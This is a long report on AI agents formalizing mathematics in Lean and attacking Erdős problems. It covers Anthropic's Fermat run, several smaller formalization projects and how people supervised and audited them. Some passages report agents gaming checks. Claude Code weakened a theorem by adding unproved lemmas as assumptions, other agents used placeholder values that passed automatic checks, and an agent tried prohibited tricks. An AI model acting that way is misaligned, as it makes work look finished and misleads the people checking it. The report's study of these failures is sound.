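Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize the theorem by hand, examined the code. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he notes that the code's main argument works only for primes from 17 upward. *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean* (Best, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2025), an earlier formalization written by humans, covers the smaller primes. It proves the theorem for regular primes, which include every odd prime below 37.

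### Failed attempts and the Prove2Me platform

Claude's first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, adds that the agents duplicated work. Code from these attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

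The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that members of DAPLab had built with colleagues elsewhere. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why having many agents fill in the `sorry`s in shared files doesn't work. A change to one file can force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it, and the agents' edits interfere with each other. Two agents may also state the same lemma in incompatible ways, so neither can use the other's version.

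Prove2Me gives each theorem its own entry, called a card, and stores the theorem's statement separately from its proofs. Nobody can edit a statement after publication. A proof can import any other statement on the platform, even one that has no proof yet. The platform then records that the theorem holds if the imported statements do, and those statements become new tasks.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the sensitivity conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. It says that if you choose more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one chosen corner has √n or more chosen neighbors. The proof imports three main lemmas:

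- A certain matrix that describes the whole cube has √n as half of its eigenvalues and −√n as the other half.
- If you keep only the rows and columns for the chosen corners, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √n. This follows from Cauchy's interlace theorem.
- Some chosen corner has at least as many chosen neighbors as this eigenvalue.

Three agents can prove these lemmas at the same time without compiling the main theorem or each other's work. When the last lemma has a proof, the platform marks the conjecture as proved. An agent can also disprove a lemma. In this project, one agent proposed a statement that lacked a boundary condition, a second agent disproved it, and the first proposed a corrected version.

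Anthropic credits the platform with three improvements. The graph of statements showed agents what to prove next, so they didn't need to remember the state of the whole project. Keeping statements and proofs in separate files made compilation faster. Each statement also had a description in ordinary language, so agents could search for existing results instead of proving them again.

The successful run used a new harness built around the Prove2Me platform, but it also had code from the failed attempts. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* nevertheless claims that the platform was the only thing that changed between failure and success, which Anthropic doesn't say. Chen and colleagues say that in their own case studies, on other theorems and textbooks, they can't separate the effect of the platform from that of better models. The agents' difficulties suggest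 that coordination was a serious obstacle. But Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the Fermat project, also leads the group behind Prove2Me, so a controlled comparison by somebody else would be more convincing.

### Eleven days in August

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the run lasted from August 7 to August 17. The agents finished the part that depends on Mazur's work on the fifth day and the central step of Ribet's argument on the eighth. They completed the Langlands–Tunnell part on the morning of the last day. At 10 p.m. that day, an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked the whole theorem as proved.

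The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, an agent that had already written the hard part of a step for a different proof completed the step in two hours and 16 minutes. Another agent had expected it to take weeks.

Agents usually reviewed each new statement before anyone tried to prove it. Lean wouldn't accept a proof of a false lemma, but without review, agents could waste days looking for one. On the last evening, Claude found that a lemma it had approved was false, after another agent's objection led it to recheck. The argument for the lemma assumed that if multiplying two maps by r gives the same result, the maps must be equal. This can fail, as it does on a 12-hour clock, where 1 and 7 are different but doubling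 either gives 2.

Claude chose most of the excerpts these examples come from, and Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematical claims in the excerpts. The examples show that the reviews caught some errors, but not how many errors the reviews missed.

### What people contributed

People chose the theorem and the platform, and wrote the one-line Lean statement of the goal. Anthropic says they wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. It doesn't say whether a person or Claude chose the 1995 exposition as the source.

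During the run, people offered encouragement and occasionally set priorities. Peng told the agents, for example, that "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Such an instruction takes some mathematical judgment, because it identifies an object that the proof needs and that is worth building early. The Next Web describes the human input as two sentences, but Anthropic presents the instructions it quotes as examples and gives no total.

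The agents also built on a great deal of earlier human work, including Mathlib, the published proof and the research it cites. The opening steps followed the plan of Buzzard's project, and 106 files contain code adapted from that project or from the formalization by Best and colleagues. The run is good evidence that Claude can formalize known mathematics on a very large scale with little guidance, but not that it could have found the proof.

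### Checking a proof that nobody can read

Excluding boilerplate and code from earlier attempts, the agents produced about ten lines of Lean per second around the clock. At one second per line and eight hours a day, a person would need a year to read the 10.5 million lines that aren't boilerplate, and far longer to understand them. Reading the agents' six billion tokens of reasoning at 250 words per minute would take more than 30 years without a break. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that an Anthropic researcher released an even longer Lean proof in November, about 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis.

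People could still supervise the project by following progress on the graph, changing priorities and questioning the agents. They could also check the finished proof without reading it. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists four questions, published by Buzzard in November, to ask about any proof that someone claims to have verified in Lean.

**Is the statement right?** Written out in full, Mathlib's version of the theorem amounts to this:

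```lean
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ,
  a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

A person can check the theorem's statement in a minute. It mentions no elliptic curves or modular forms, so the final result doesn't depend on whether the agents defined those in the usual way. In Prove2Me, a person normally approves a project's main definitions and milestones as well as its goal. Here the agents wrote and reviewed the definitions and milestones themselves, which was safe only because the goal didn't depend on them. A theorem about modular forms would have needed much more human checking.

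Prove2Me's "Proved" label did not establish that the whole proof compiled, because the platform had checked each proof separately and accepted imported statements without checking their proofs. One agent told the team that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The next morning, the team recompiled every card outside the platform, and a day later it built the whole proof as a single Lean project. Buzzard also compiled the code himself, which took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, even with 96 processor cores.

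Anthropic ran comparator against a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in the file and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Buzzard also ran comparator, and the proof passed.

Two checks suggest that the proof does not exploit a bug in Lean. The independent kernel nanoda, which Anthropic had modified slightly to make it faster, accepted every declaration. According to The Next Web, Buzzard also had an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the roughly 100 lines it found, saw that they defined a convenience tactic, and concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why such checks are worthwhile. It describes a bogus proof of the same theorem that relied on a bug in Lean's compiled code,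 although the proof's list of axioms revealed the problem by including one beyond Lean's standard three.

Together, these checks are very strong evidence that the proof is correct. The code is public, so outsiders can repeat the checks, but they can't repeat the run itself because the model isn't public.

The checks also don't cover what the agents did while writing the proof. Prove2Me requires agents that can run code and call the platform over a network, which is much more access than Gemini had in AlphaProof Nexus. In the Fermat run, agents could also post in the team's chat. Anthropic describes the checks on the proof in detail but doesn't say what else the agents could access or how anyone monitored them. With so much output, that monitoring would have had to be mostly automatic.

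### Could anyone reuse the code?

Buzzard told Anthropic that the proof's many layers show that AI formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon". That is true of the agents, which built thousands of theorems on top of one another. Other people would find it harder. Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof with Buzzard's project about two weeks after the run, and its answer was quite critical:

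- Roughly two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files.
- Generated preambles, which keep each proof's settings fixed, account for 31% of the code by size.
- Moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 broke many of the proofs, and 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs.
- The published code has no comments. The agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, so the team removed them.
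- The major theorems appear only in the special cases that this proof needs. Someone who wants Ribet's theorem for another purpose can't take the general version from here.

Much of the duplication comes from proving each card in isolation, which allowed dozens of agents to work at once but also meant that they kept writing the same small lemmas. Mathlib's contributors instead try to prove each result once, in a general form, and put it where others will find it.

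Claude concluded that the proof would fail many of Mathlib's entry rules and that people could at best use parts of it as a reference for their own versions. Even clean code would have to wait, since Mathlib has around 3,000 open contributions and doesn't accept reviews by AI, according to The Next Web. Agents can now write formal mathematics much faster than the community can absorb it, and Buzzard, a Mathlib maintainer, says human reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-generated code because most of it is poor.

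### Buzzard's project since the announcement

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that Buzzard laughed in April when someone asked whether AI would help with his project. In September, Buzzard congratulated Anthropic and called the result exciting, but wrote that mathematicians learn essentially nothing about the theorem from it. He was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right, and the formalization follows the early literature without adding to it. But he was impressed that agents could formalize thousands of pages of research in 11 days. He expects this to make new papers easier to review and to expose results that experts assume but nobody has written down properly.

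His own project continues, with funding of £1 million over five years that runs until 2029. He had promised to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, and Anthropic's proof goes well beyond that. But he had also promised to add basic objects from modern number theory to Mathlib, and to write an interactive guide to the modern proof, which takes a different route. He doubts that Anthropic will write such a guide.

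The difference in aims was clear before Claude's run. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard explains that he spent most of 2025 working with others to show that a certain space of automorphic forms is finite-dimensional. He could have assumed this result, which had been known since the 1960s, but he wanted some of the key definitions in Mathlib, where other people could use them.

Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million. The Next Web estimates that the output tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of Fable 5.1. This doesn't settle the question, because it leaves out staff, input tokens and computers for running Lean, and because Anthropic doesn't pay list price for its own model.

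### Vinogradov's theorem on three subscriptions

Anthropic researchers also tried Prove2Me on a much smaller budget, using three personal Claude Max plans. In three days, the agents formalized Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The proof uses the Hardy–Littlewood circle method, which evaluates an integral to count the ways to write a number as such a sum.

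Chen and colleagues estimate that a Max plan costs about $200 a month, so three cost about $600. They report similar costs for four earlier projects on the platform, which each produced between 17,000 and 151,000 lines of Lean. Because the plans are flat-rate, these figures reflect what a small group of mathematicians would have to pay, not what the computation cost the companies that provided it.

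Anthropic concludes that people with consumer subscriptions could formalize major results together. The Vinogradov run supports this for a classic theorem with a well-understood proof. It is weaker evidence than the Fermat run because Anthropic gives no details of the human guidance and mentions no outside check. By September, Prove2Me was open to the public and hosted 186 projects, according to DAPLab, so people outside Anthropic could test the claim.

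## Other long formalization runs and who supervised them

Anthropic's Fermat run needed little human direction, but it used a model that outsiders can't get and a budget that the company hasn't disclosed. Several smaller projects relied on systems that anyone could rent, and some of them kept much better records of what people did. Supervising a formalization involves four kinds of work:

- choosing the definitions and theorem statements, and checking that they mean what they should
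- steering the plan, by deciding what to prove next and by what route
- repairing proofs that fail
- auditing the finished code for faults that the proof checker can't detect

Coding agents have taken over some of this work much faster than the rest.

### Five projects

In late 2025, Josef Urban, a researcher in automated reasoning, had a coding agent formalize the general topology chapters of a standard textbook by James Munkres. He used Megalodon, a proof assistant so obscure that the models had probably seen little code for it (*130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, 2026). Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, including Urban, then had agents formalize the same chapters in Isabelle/HOL, one of the most mature proof assistants (*Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL*, 2026).

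The sphere-packing project had far more human preparation. Maryna Viazovska proved in 2016 that no packing of equal balls in eight-dimensional space is denser than the E₈ lattice packing, which fills π⁴/384, or about 25%, of the space. She and Sidharth Hariharan began formalizing the result in March 2024, and Gauss, a system from the company Math, Inc., completed the proof in February 2026. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues call Gauss an autoformalization model in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026). Its design is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it counts as a specialized prover.

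The VML project, named after the Vlasov–Maxwell–Landau equations, formalized a new theorem about plasma. Under certain smoothness conditions, a plasma in a steady state has the same bell-shaped distribution of velocities everywhere, no electric field and a constant magnetic field. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, Ilin (2026) describes getting the proof from Gemini DeepThink, checking it by hand, and having Claude Code turn it into Lean with help from Aristotle.

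*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the last project, a harness for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The team ran it three times on two recent papers that cover four Erdős problems. AI systems had helped find the proofs in both.

| Project | System | Time | Lines | Cost | Prepared by people | Intervention during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban: topology in Megalodon | Codex with ChatGPT 5.2 | 2 weeks | about 130,000 | about $100 | Textbook, core library, instructions | A few special requests |
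| Bryant and colleagues: topology in Isabelle | Codex with ChatGPT 5.2, then Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 24 active days | 85,472 | about $160 for the Claude phase | Textbook, standard library, instructions | 129 messages in the Claude phase |
| Hariharan and colleagues: sphere packing | Gauss | 5 days | from 20,000 to 80,000 | not given | Definitions, main statement, blueprint, 20,000 lines of Lean | not given |
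| Ilin: VML | Claude Code, Gemini DeepThink, Aristotle | 10 days | 10,445 | $200 | A question about plasma, but no Lean | 229 prompts, about 50 hours of supervision |
| Zhang and colleagues: Erdős papers | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 64 hours for three runs, without waits for checks | 23,105 | $1,070 at API prices | Two papers, target statements | none reported |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Harness based on Claude Code, unreleased model | 11 days | about 13 million | not disclosed | Published proof, one-line statement, some reused Lean | Encouragement, occasional priorities |

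Urban, Bryant and Ilin report what people paid for flat-rate subscriptions, while the LeanMarathon figure is what the tokens would have cost at list price. List prices are much higher. Bryant and colleagues estimate that the Claude phase would have cost $8,895 at list price, and Ilin estimates about $6,300 for the VML project. Runs like these are cheap for mathematicians as long as companies keep selling subscriptions on such generous terms.

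Line counts are also a poor measure of how much mathematics a project contains. The longest proof in the Megalodon run, for a step of the Tietze extension theorem, takes 10,369 lines. In Isabelle, the proof of the theorem itself takes 324 lines, and the whole section with its supporting lemmas takes 3,597. Isabelle's library already contained much of the analysis that the Megalodon agent had to build.

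For Gauss, the table covers only dimension 8. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts Gauss's combined total for dimensions 8 and 24 at about 200,000 lines. In dimension 24, Gauss worked from the original paper, with no human blueprint.

### Repairing proofs

People have almost stopped writing the formal proofs themselves. Ilin wrote no Lean, and Bryant and colleagues deliberately left all the Isabelle code to the agents. LeanMarathon's agents proved all 258 lemmas and theorems in their three runs. People had written a quarter of the sphere-packing code before Gauss started, but Gauss filled the remaining gaps, including one that had held the project up. That gap was the proof that the Fourier transform leaves one of the two components of Viazovska's special function unchanged and reverses the sign of the other, which her argument depends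 on.

General agents sometimes left the detailed proving to a specialized prover. In the VML project, Claude Code sent 220 lemmas to Aristotle, which proved 111, disproved 28, and returned 66 with gaps. The other 15 submissions failed.

The Isabelle agents used a much older kind of specialized tool. Isabelle's `sledgehammer` command gives a goal to conventional automatic provers, which search for a proof without a language model. The agents learned to write each proof as a skeleton with `sorry` at every step, check that the skeleton compiled, and run `sledgehammer` on all the steps at once. When `sledgehammer` failed on a step, they split that step into smaller ones. Bryant and colleagues credit this method for much of the difference between their run, which left no gaps, and the Megalodon run, which left many.

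Agents can also repair errors in the mathematics they formalize. One of the papers in the LeanMarathon test assumes that every term in one stretch of a sequence is large, although its conditions allow one of them to be small. One agent noticed the problem while trying to prove the step. Another fixed it by weakening an earlier lemma, and the theorem still held.

### Steering the plan

Urban used a script that watched the agent's terminal and, whenever nothing had changed for 60 seconds, sent it the same prompt to follow its instruction file and keep working. He estimates that the script did this 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks. He gave the agent every permission, but only inside a sandbox. The agent did no serious harm, but it sometimes got the location of its files wrong, and he felt this justified the sandbox.

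Much of the guidance had moved into the instruction file, which was in its 14th version. Many of its rules came from earlier failures. For example, after the agent threw away 9,000 lines, more than a day's work, a new rule required it to compare file sizes after every backup. When Urban directly ordered the agent to work only on Urysohn's lemma, it began trying tricks that the file prohibited, and he had to remind it to follow the rules.

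The Tietze proof shows how much work a bad plan can waste when nobody is supervising the agent. The textbook's argument uses an infinite sum of functions, but Munkres covers the necessary facts about limits several chapters later. Instead of moving that material earlier, the agent wrote out the terms of the sum one by one. The proof grew from 865 lines to 5,408 in almost four hours before the agent found the right approach without help. A mathematician would have seen the problem almost immediately.

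In the Claude phase of the Isabelle project, a script sent 83% of the messages. Of the 129 that people wrote, 59 were corrections. The most common corrections were about the agent's working habits rather than its mathematics: using slow tactics without limits, running Isabelle more often than necessary, and skipping hard theorems for easy ones. One person told it to "please stop jumping around looking for low hanging fruit".

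Ilin steered much more closely, sending a prompt roughly every 13 minutes of supervision. Later in the project, he set up a loop that prompted the agents every ten minutes to criticize the code, prove what was missing and clean up. As in Ilin's project, a mathematician directs the formalization of an already understood argument in many such projects, according to *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026). But Archon, the formalization agent that Ju and colleagues built, formalized one research result without help and another after a one-sentence hint.

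LeanMarathon tries to remove steering from the run altogether by dividing the work among four kinds of agent:

1. A *Blueprinter* reads the paper and writes a Lean file that states every lemma, with `sorry` for each proof.
2. A *Target-Reviewer* compares the main theorems with statements that people supplied. Proving starts only after it finds no mismatch.
3. *Workers* each try to prove one lemma whose dependencies already have proofs. They can add helper lemmas but can't change the statement they were given. If it looks wrong, they report it.
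4. A *Refiner* reads these reports and repairs the plan, using the paper as a guide.

Software rejected any edit outside an agent's assigned area, so Workers could run at the same time without interfering with each other. None of the 135 proofs they merged caused a conflict.

The first version of this design failed. On one of the papers, it ran for about 12 days, restarted its plan about eight times, and left 26 gaps without proving any of the four main theorems. Its Refiner couldn't see the paper, so it invented machinery that the proof didn't need. Workers were allowed to give up on lemmas that looked too long, and they often did. People stepped in twice to bring the plan back in line with the paper, but it had drifted too far. After Zhang and colleagues changed both rules and started again, the agents finished in about three days.

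The final runs were autonomous in the sense that nobody directed the proofs. But people had redesigned the harness after watching it fail on one of the two test papers. They also changed Lean's time limit for each proof, possibly during the final run, since the first example of the new limit's effect comes from after the restart.

### LeanMarathon against Aristotle

LeanMarathon completed the formalizations of both papers. Zhang and colleagues gave Aristotle the same papers and target statements and let it run until it stopped. On the paper where their first harness had failed, it ran for more than 40 hours and produced 751 lines with two gaps, both in the hardest parts of the argument. On problem 1196, it ran for more than 24 hours and produced a 24-line file whose only theorem had `sorry` for a proof.

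The LeanMarathon team ran this comparison on its own system, which it had already spent weeks adapting to one of the papers. The team doesn't report what Aristotle's runs cost or show that the budgets were similar. Still, Aristotle wasn't close on either paper, which suggests that in June 2026 a general model in a good harness could formalize whole papers that one leading specialized prover could not. The harness mattered a great deal, since the first LeanMarathon design had also failed on one of these papers. Aristotle's failure doesn't extend to every company's system, because Math, Inc.'s Gauss had already formalized problem 1196 in about 4,000 lines.

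### Definitions and statements

The work of specifying what to prove has shrunk much less. For sphere packing, people wrote the definitions and stated the main theorem before the Gauss agent began. For LeanMarathon, people supplied the targets. When agents wrote the statements themselves, they made serious mistakes that Lean accepted.

The worst recurring problem in the VML project was what Ilin calls hypothesis creep. When Claude Code couldn't prove a difficult lemma, it often added the lemma to the main theorem as an assumption. Four days into the project, the theorem had 42 assumptions. The code compiled and the number of gaps stayed low, but the theorem was becoming weaker. In the extreme case, an agent could prove any theorem by assuming its conclusion. Ilin repeatedly told Claude Code to leave a `sorry` instead, so that the gap would stay visible. The final version has 12 assumptions,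 and a separate theorem confirms that at least one physical state satisfies them all. Experts on the Lean forum had suggested this check because a theorem with contradictory assumptions is true but useless. Even so, an expert reviewer found an error in a definition after the project was complete.

The topology textbook gives a simpler example. A topology on a space X is a collection of subsets of X, called open sets, that satisfies certain rules. The agents' Isabelle definition left out the requirement that open sets be subsets of X. Under this definition, the collection {∅, {0}, {1}, {0, 1}} counts as a topology on the one-point space {0}, although 1 isn't in the space.

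Theorems that assume the faulty definition of a topology still hold for real topologies, because every real topology satisfies that weaker definition. Bryant and colleagues say that no theorem is wrong as a result of the fault, since each one explicitly assumes that it is dealing with a topology. That explanation isn't quite right, because those assumptions use the faulty definition. But when a theorem concludes that something *is* a topology, the weak definition makes it prove less than it appears to.

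Some harnesses now test definitions before using them. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) presents Theo, which runs in Claude Code and formalizes research papers from their PDF and LaTeX source. When Theo defines a new concept, it writes down well-known facts about it and tries to prove them, much as programmers write unit tests. This could have caught the error in the topology definition, because "every open set is a subset of the space" is an obvious fact to test and can't be proved from that definition. Theo also removes comments that could bias the models checking its Lean code, then has them translate the code back into English and compare the result with the paper.

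Theo formalized the main theorems of seven papers and found a gap in one published proof. Human experts checked that the Lean code matched the papers. They also had to consider extra axioms in five of the seven formalizations, where Theo assumed results from earlier research instead of proving them.

*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of the remaining problem. Its harness translated 143 statements from theoretical computer science into Lean. Nearly all of the translations compiled, but only about 57 to 62% had the right meaning, so a check that relies on compilation would have missed errors in about two in five. Claude Code and Codex did worse with the same models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The strongest closed models might do better.

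LeanMarathon's reviewer caught some subtle errors of this kind. Lean defines the sum of a divergent series as zero, so an early version of the theorem for problem 1196 gave an upper bound that held trivially for such series. The agents added a condition that the series converges. But in another run, on a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, Mathlib lacked most of the necessary number theory, so the agents represented a number field, a basic object in the proof, with a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. This passed every automatic check, and the run stalled only when later steps needed the real object.

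### Auditing the result

Urban asked ChatGPT to choose and assess 30 major results from the Megalodon run. It approved all of them, with at most mild criticism, and Urban warned that the assessment could be wrong. For the Isabelle version, people reviewed about 53,000 lines in detail and sampled the rest. They found problems that a zero count of `sorry` couldn't reveal:

- The theorem that compares the product and box topologies left out the condition that distinguishes them.
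- A lemma with the same number as one in the textbook only restated the definition of connectedness.
- The code defined "countable" twice, although Isabelle's library already had an identical definition.
- Some theorems had unnecessary assumptions.
- Sequential compactness and a theorem about it were missing, although the paper claims to cover every numbered result. The reviewers worked from a version three days older than the final one, so the agents may have added them later.

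The code was also hard to combine with other work. The agents had chosen their own definition of a topological space, which doesn't fit Isabelle's existing library, so they had to prove many basic facts again. Their proof of Urysohn's metrization theorem takes 1,196 lines. Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, used Claude Opus 4.6 and the existing library to get a 275-line proof in about two and a half hours. His choice to start from the library made the proof shorter and more useful to others.

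Gauss produced similar problems even though people had given it good definitions. Hariharan and colleagues found proofs hundreds of lines long, repeated arguments, and separate lemmas for facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. Gauss also proved special cases of theorems already in Mathlib. Cutting the code from 80,000 lines to 60,000 in a later pass turned out to be harder than generating the proof. In April, people were still bringing the code up to Mathlib's standards and working out how closely it followed the intended argument.

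That cleanup was central to the project's purpose. Like Buzzard with Fermat, the participants wanted to understand a result they already trusted and to build libraries for later work, and a proof that nobody can maintain does little for either aim. Bryant and colleagues are more optimistic about their own code. They estimate that an expert could fix the definitions and shorten the proofs in days rather than weeks, but nobody had done it at the time of their paper.

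## General models on open Erdős problems

A formalization run starts from an existing proof, but for an open problem someone has to find the proof first. In late 2025 and early 2026, general language models began finding proofs for Erdős problems, often with a specialized prover such as Aristotle writing them in Lean. The specialized prover soon became optional. Some of the best-known results of 2026 came from general models working in ordinary English, with Lean used later or not at all.

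Many of the first successes were literature searches. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the problems, and it pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently gone on leave to work at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped get about 100 problems marked as solved in the months after October 2025, mostly through searches like these.

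### Problem 728: a formal proof before a readable one

In early 2026, OpenAI's general model GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's specialized prover Aristotle together solved Erdős Problem 728 with a new proof. Their final product was written in Lean rather than as a paper. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that a person, Sothanaphan, then translated the proof into a conventional argument that mathematicians could read.

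In a social media post, Tao called the result a milestone and said that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously". But people had given the AI feedback after a first attempt, and the community around the Erdős problems website had worked out what the question was meant to ask. Tao knew of no earlier proof, though the literature contained similar results with similar proofs.

Lean could verify the proof but not the community's interpretation of the question. The two systems produced the result together, so it also doesn't show what either could have done alone.

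### Problem 1196, from prompt to Lean

Problem 1196, which Erdős posed in 1966, is better documented. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The primes are one example. The numbers from 51 to 100 are another, because even twice the smallest is more than 100. The problem is to determine how large a certain sum over the members of such a set can be.

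Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, gave the problem to ChatGPT in April 2026. The Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math’s Biggest Conference* (2026) reports that he had a solution in just over 80 minutes. ChatGPT found the argument in ordinary mathematical language, without Lean.

Price often works with Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge. Castelvecchi reports that they routinely feed ChatGPT's solutions back to it to look for errors and try again until it finds none. This is a weak check, since language models miss many errors and report some that don't exist. For problem 1196, Barreto also used Math, Inc.'s software to translate the general model's proof into Lean automatically, and Lean accepted it.

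Math, Inc.'s system is secret and may contain a specialized prover, but formalizing the result didn't require one, since LeanMarathon later did it with Codex. By June, general models could both prove this result and formalize the proof.

The argument impressed specialists more than earlier AI solutions had. People who had tried the problem usually began by restating it in terms of probability. ChatGPT kept the original formulation, but according to Tao, its proof still implied a link between the numbers and probability. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who is critical of the hype around AI in mathematics, called the result "reasonably interesting". The 80-minute figure is less informative because it covers one success and excludes failed attempts on this problem or others.

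### Aletheia's search through 700 problems

Google DeepMind took a more systematic approach with Aletheia, a group of Gemini-based agents that write and check proofs in English. The developers ran it on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. They didn't have enough experts to read all the output, so language models checked the candidate proofs first and people evaluated those that remained.

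Jiang and colleagues report that Aletheia addressed 13 of the 700 problems. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight problems already had answers in the literature. The screening did not use Lean.

Dividing 13 by 700 gives 1.9%, but Jiang and colleagues warn against treating this as a success rate for proofs. The 13 include retrieved solutions as well as new ones, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The new solutions alone come to 0.7%. That figure could be too low, because the automatic check may have rejected correct proofs that nobody read. DeepMind's later search with AlphaProof Nexus, which proved nine formal statements, avoided this problem by having Lean check the proofs, but it could only attempt questions already written in Lean.

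The division of labor between mathematicians and AI varies in later papers. In one, the mathematicians credit Aletheia with the original solution to a problem of Erdős and Graham and say that most of the remaining material came from working with AI. In another, the mathematicians credit a Gemini agent with key technical steps and include a later Lean formalization.

### The unit distance conjecture

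The unit distance problem, number 90 in Bloom's catalog, was much more prominent. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among *n* points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has nearly 2*n* such pairs. Better arrangements have somewhat more, but Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the maximum grows more slowly than *n* raised to any fixed power greater than 1, such as n^1.01.

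On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. A fixed exponent greater than 1 is therefore achievable for arbitrarily large sets of points. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems within days, and substantially improved the result within weeks.

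The model's proof was 18 pages of English, and a later project confirmed it by formalizing it in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the formalization took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the English proof could cite but Mathlib didn't contain.

Anthropic employees soon reported that the company's general model, Claude Mythos, could also solve the problem. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* describes a harness that Anthropic had built after the solution of problem 1196. Several isolated instances of Claude Code, each running Mythos, worked on possible approaches. One instance then summarized the approaches and passed them to new instances, which again worked independently. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, but it reportedly also found OpenAI's solution.

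Anthropic published a version of the proof that Claude Opus 4.7 had prepared, and The Decoder's account doesn't mention Lean. This is weaker evidence than the original disproof. Litt judged the result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's, and the claim came from Anthropic's own staff. They also already knew that the conjecture was false, which is a real advantage on a problem where most people had been trying to prove it true. Still, if the report is accurate, a coding agent found a proof of the same landmark result without a specialized prover.

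On August 1, OpenAI announced ten more results from Astra, which it had not yet released. Three of them settled Erdős problems, including problem 183, on multicolor Ramsey numbers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI published Lean proofs of all ten alongside the manuscripts, and that none of the proofs contains `sorry`, the usual marker for a gap. Only an axiom audit would show whether the proofs rely on extra assumptions.

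### Counts without a denominator

Tao started a wiki to keep track of AI work on the Erdős problems. Jiang and colleagues counted its entries on September 4, 2026, when the page stated that its data ran only to June 30 and that nobody was updating it any more. These are the six largest categories:

| Category in the wiki | Different problems |
|---|---|
| AI alone, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
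| AI alone, comparable work found afterward | 24 |
| AI alone, building on known work | 37 |
| People and AI together | 116 |
| AI literature search | 77 |
| Formalization of a proof or result | 184 |

"Alone" here means the wiki's editors considered the human contribution insignificant. The categories overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. They also include partial, incorrect and unverified results, so 57 is not the number of open problems AI had solved by itself. An entry can move from the first row to the second if somebody finds an older proof.

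The wiki also doesn't record how many problems people tried without success. Tao warned of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). He thought the models were very good at searching long lists for the easy problems, which is tedious work that people don't want to do.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, adds other information that announcements often leave out: the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Problem 728, for example, had closely related work in the literature, and its solution needed human feedback. OpenAI's strongest results came from internal models, and Epoch AI notes that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind such results. A proof can be correct regardless of these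 details, but one proof is weak evidence of how often the same model would succeed on other problems.

The backlog of unchecked proofs is also growing. Tao writes that the Erdős problems website already has dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of them probably correct. For a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some submitters say they aren't qualified to do so. Writing these proofs in Lean would settle whether the arguments are valid, but someone would still have to check the formal statements.

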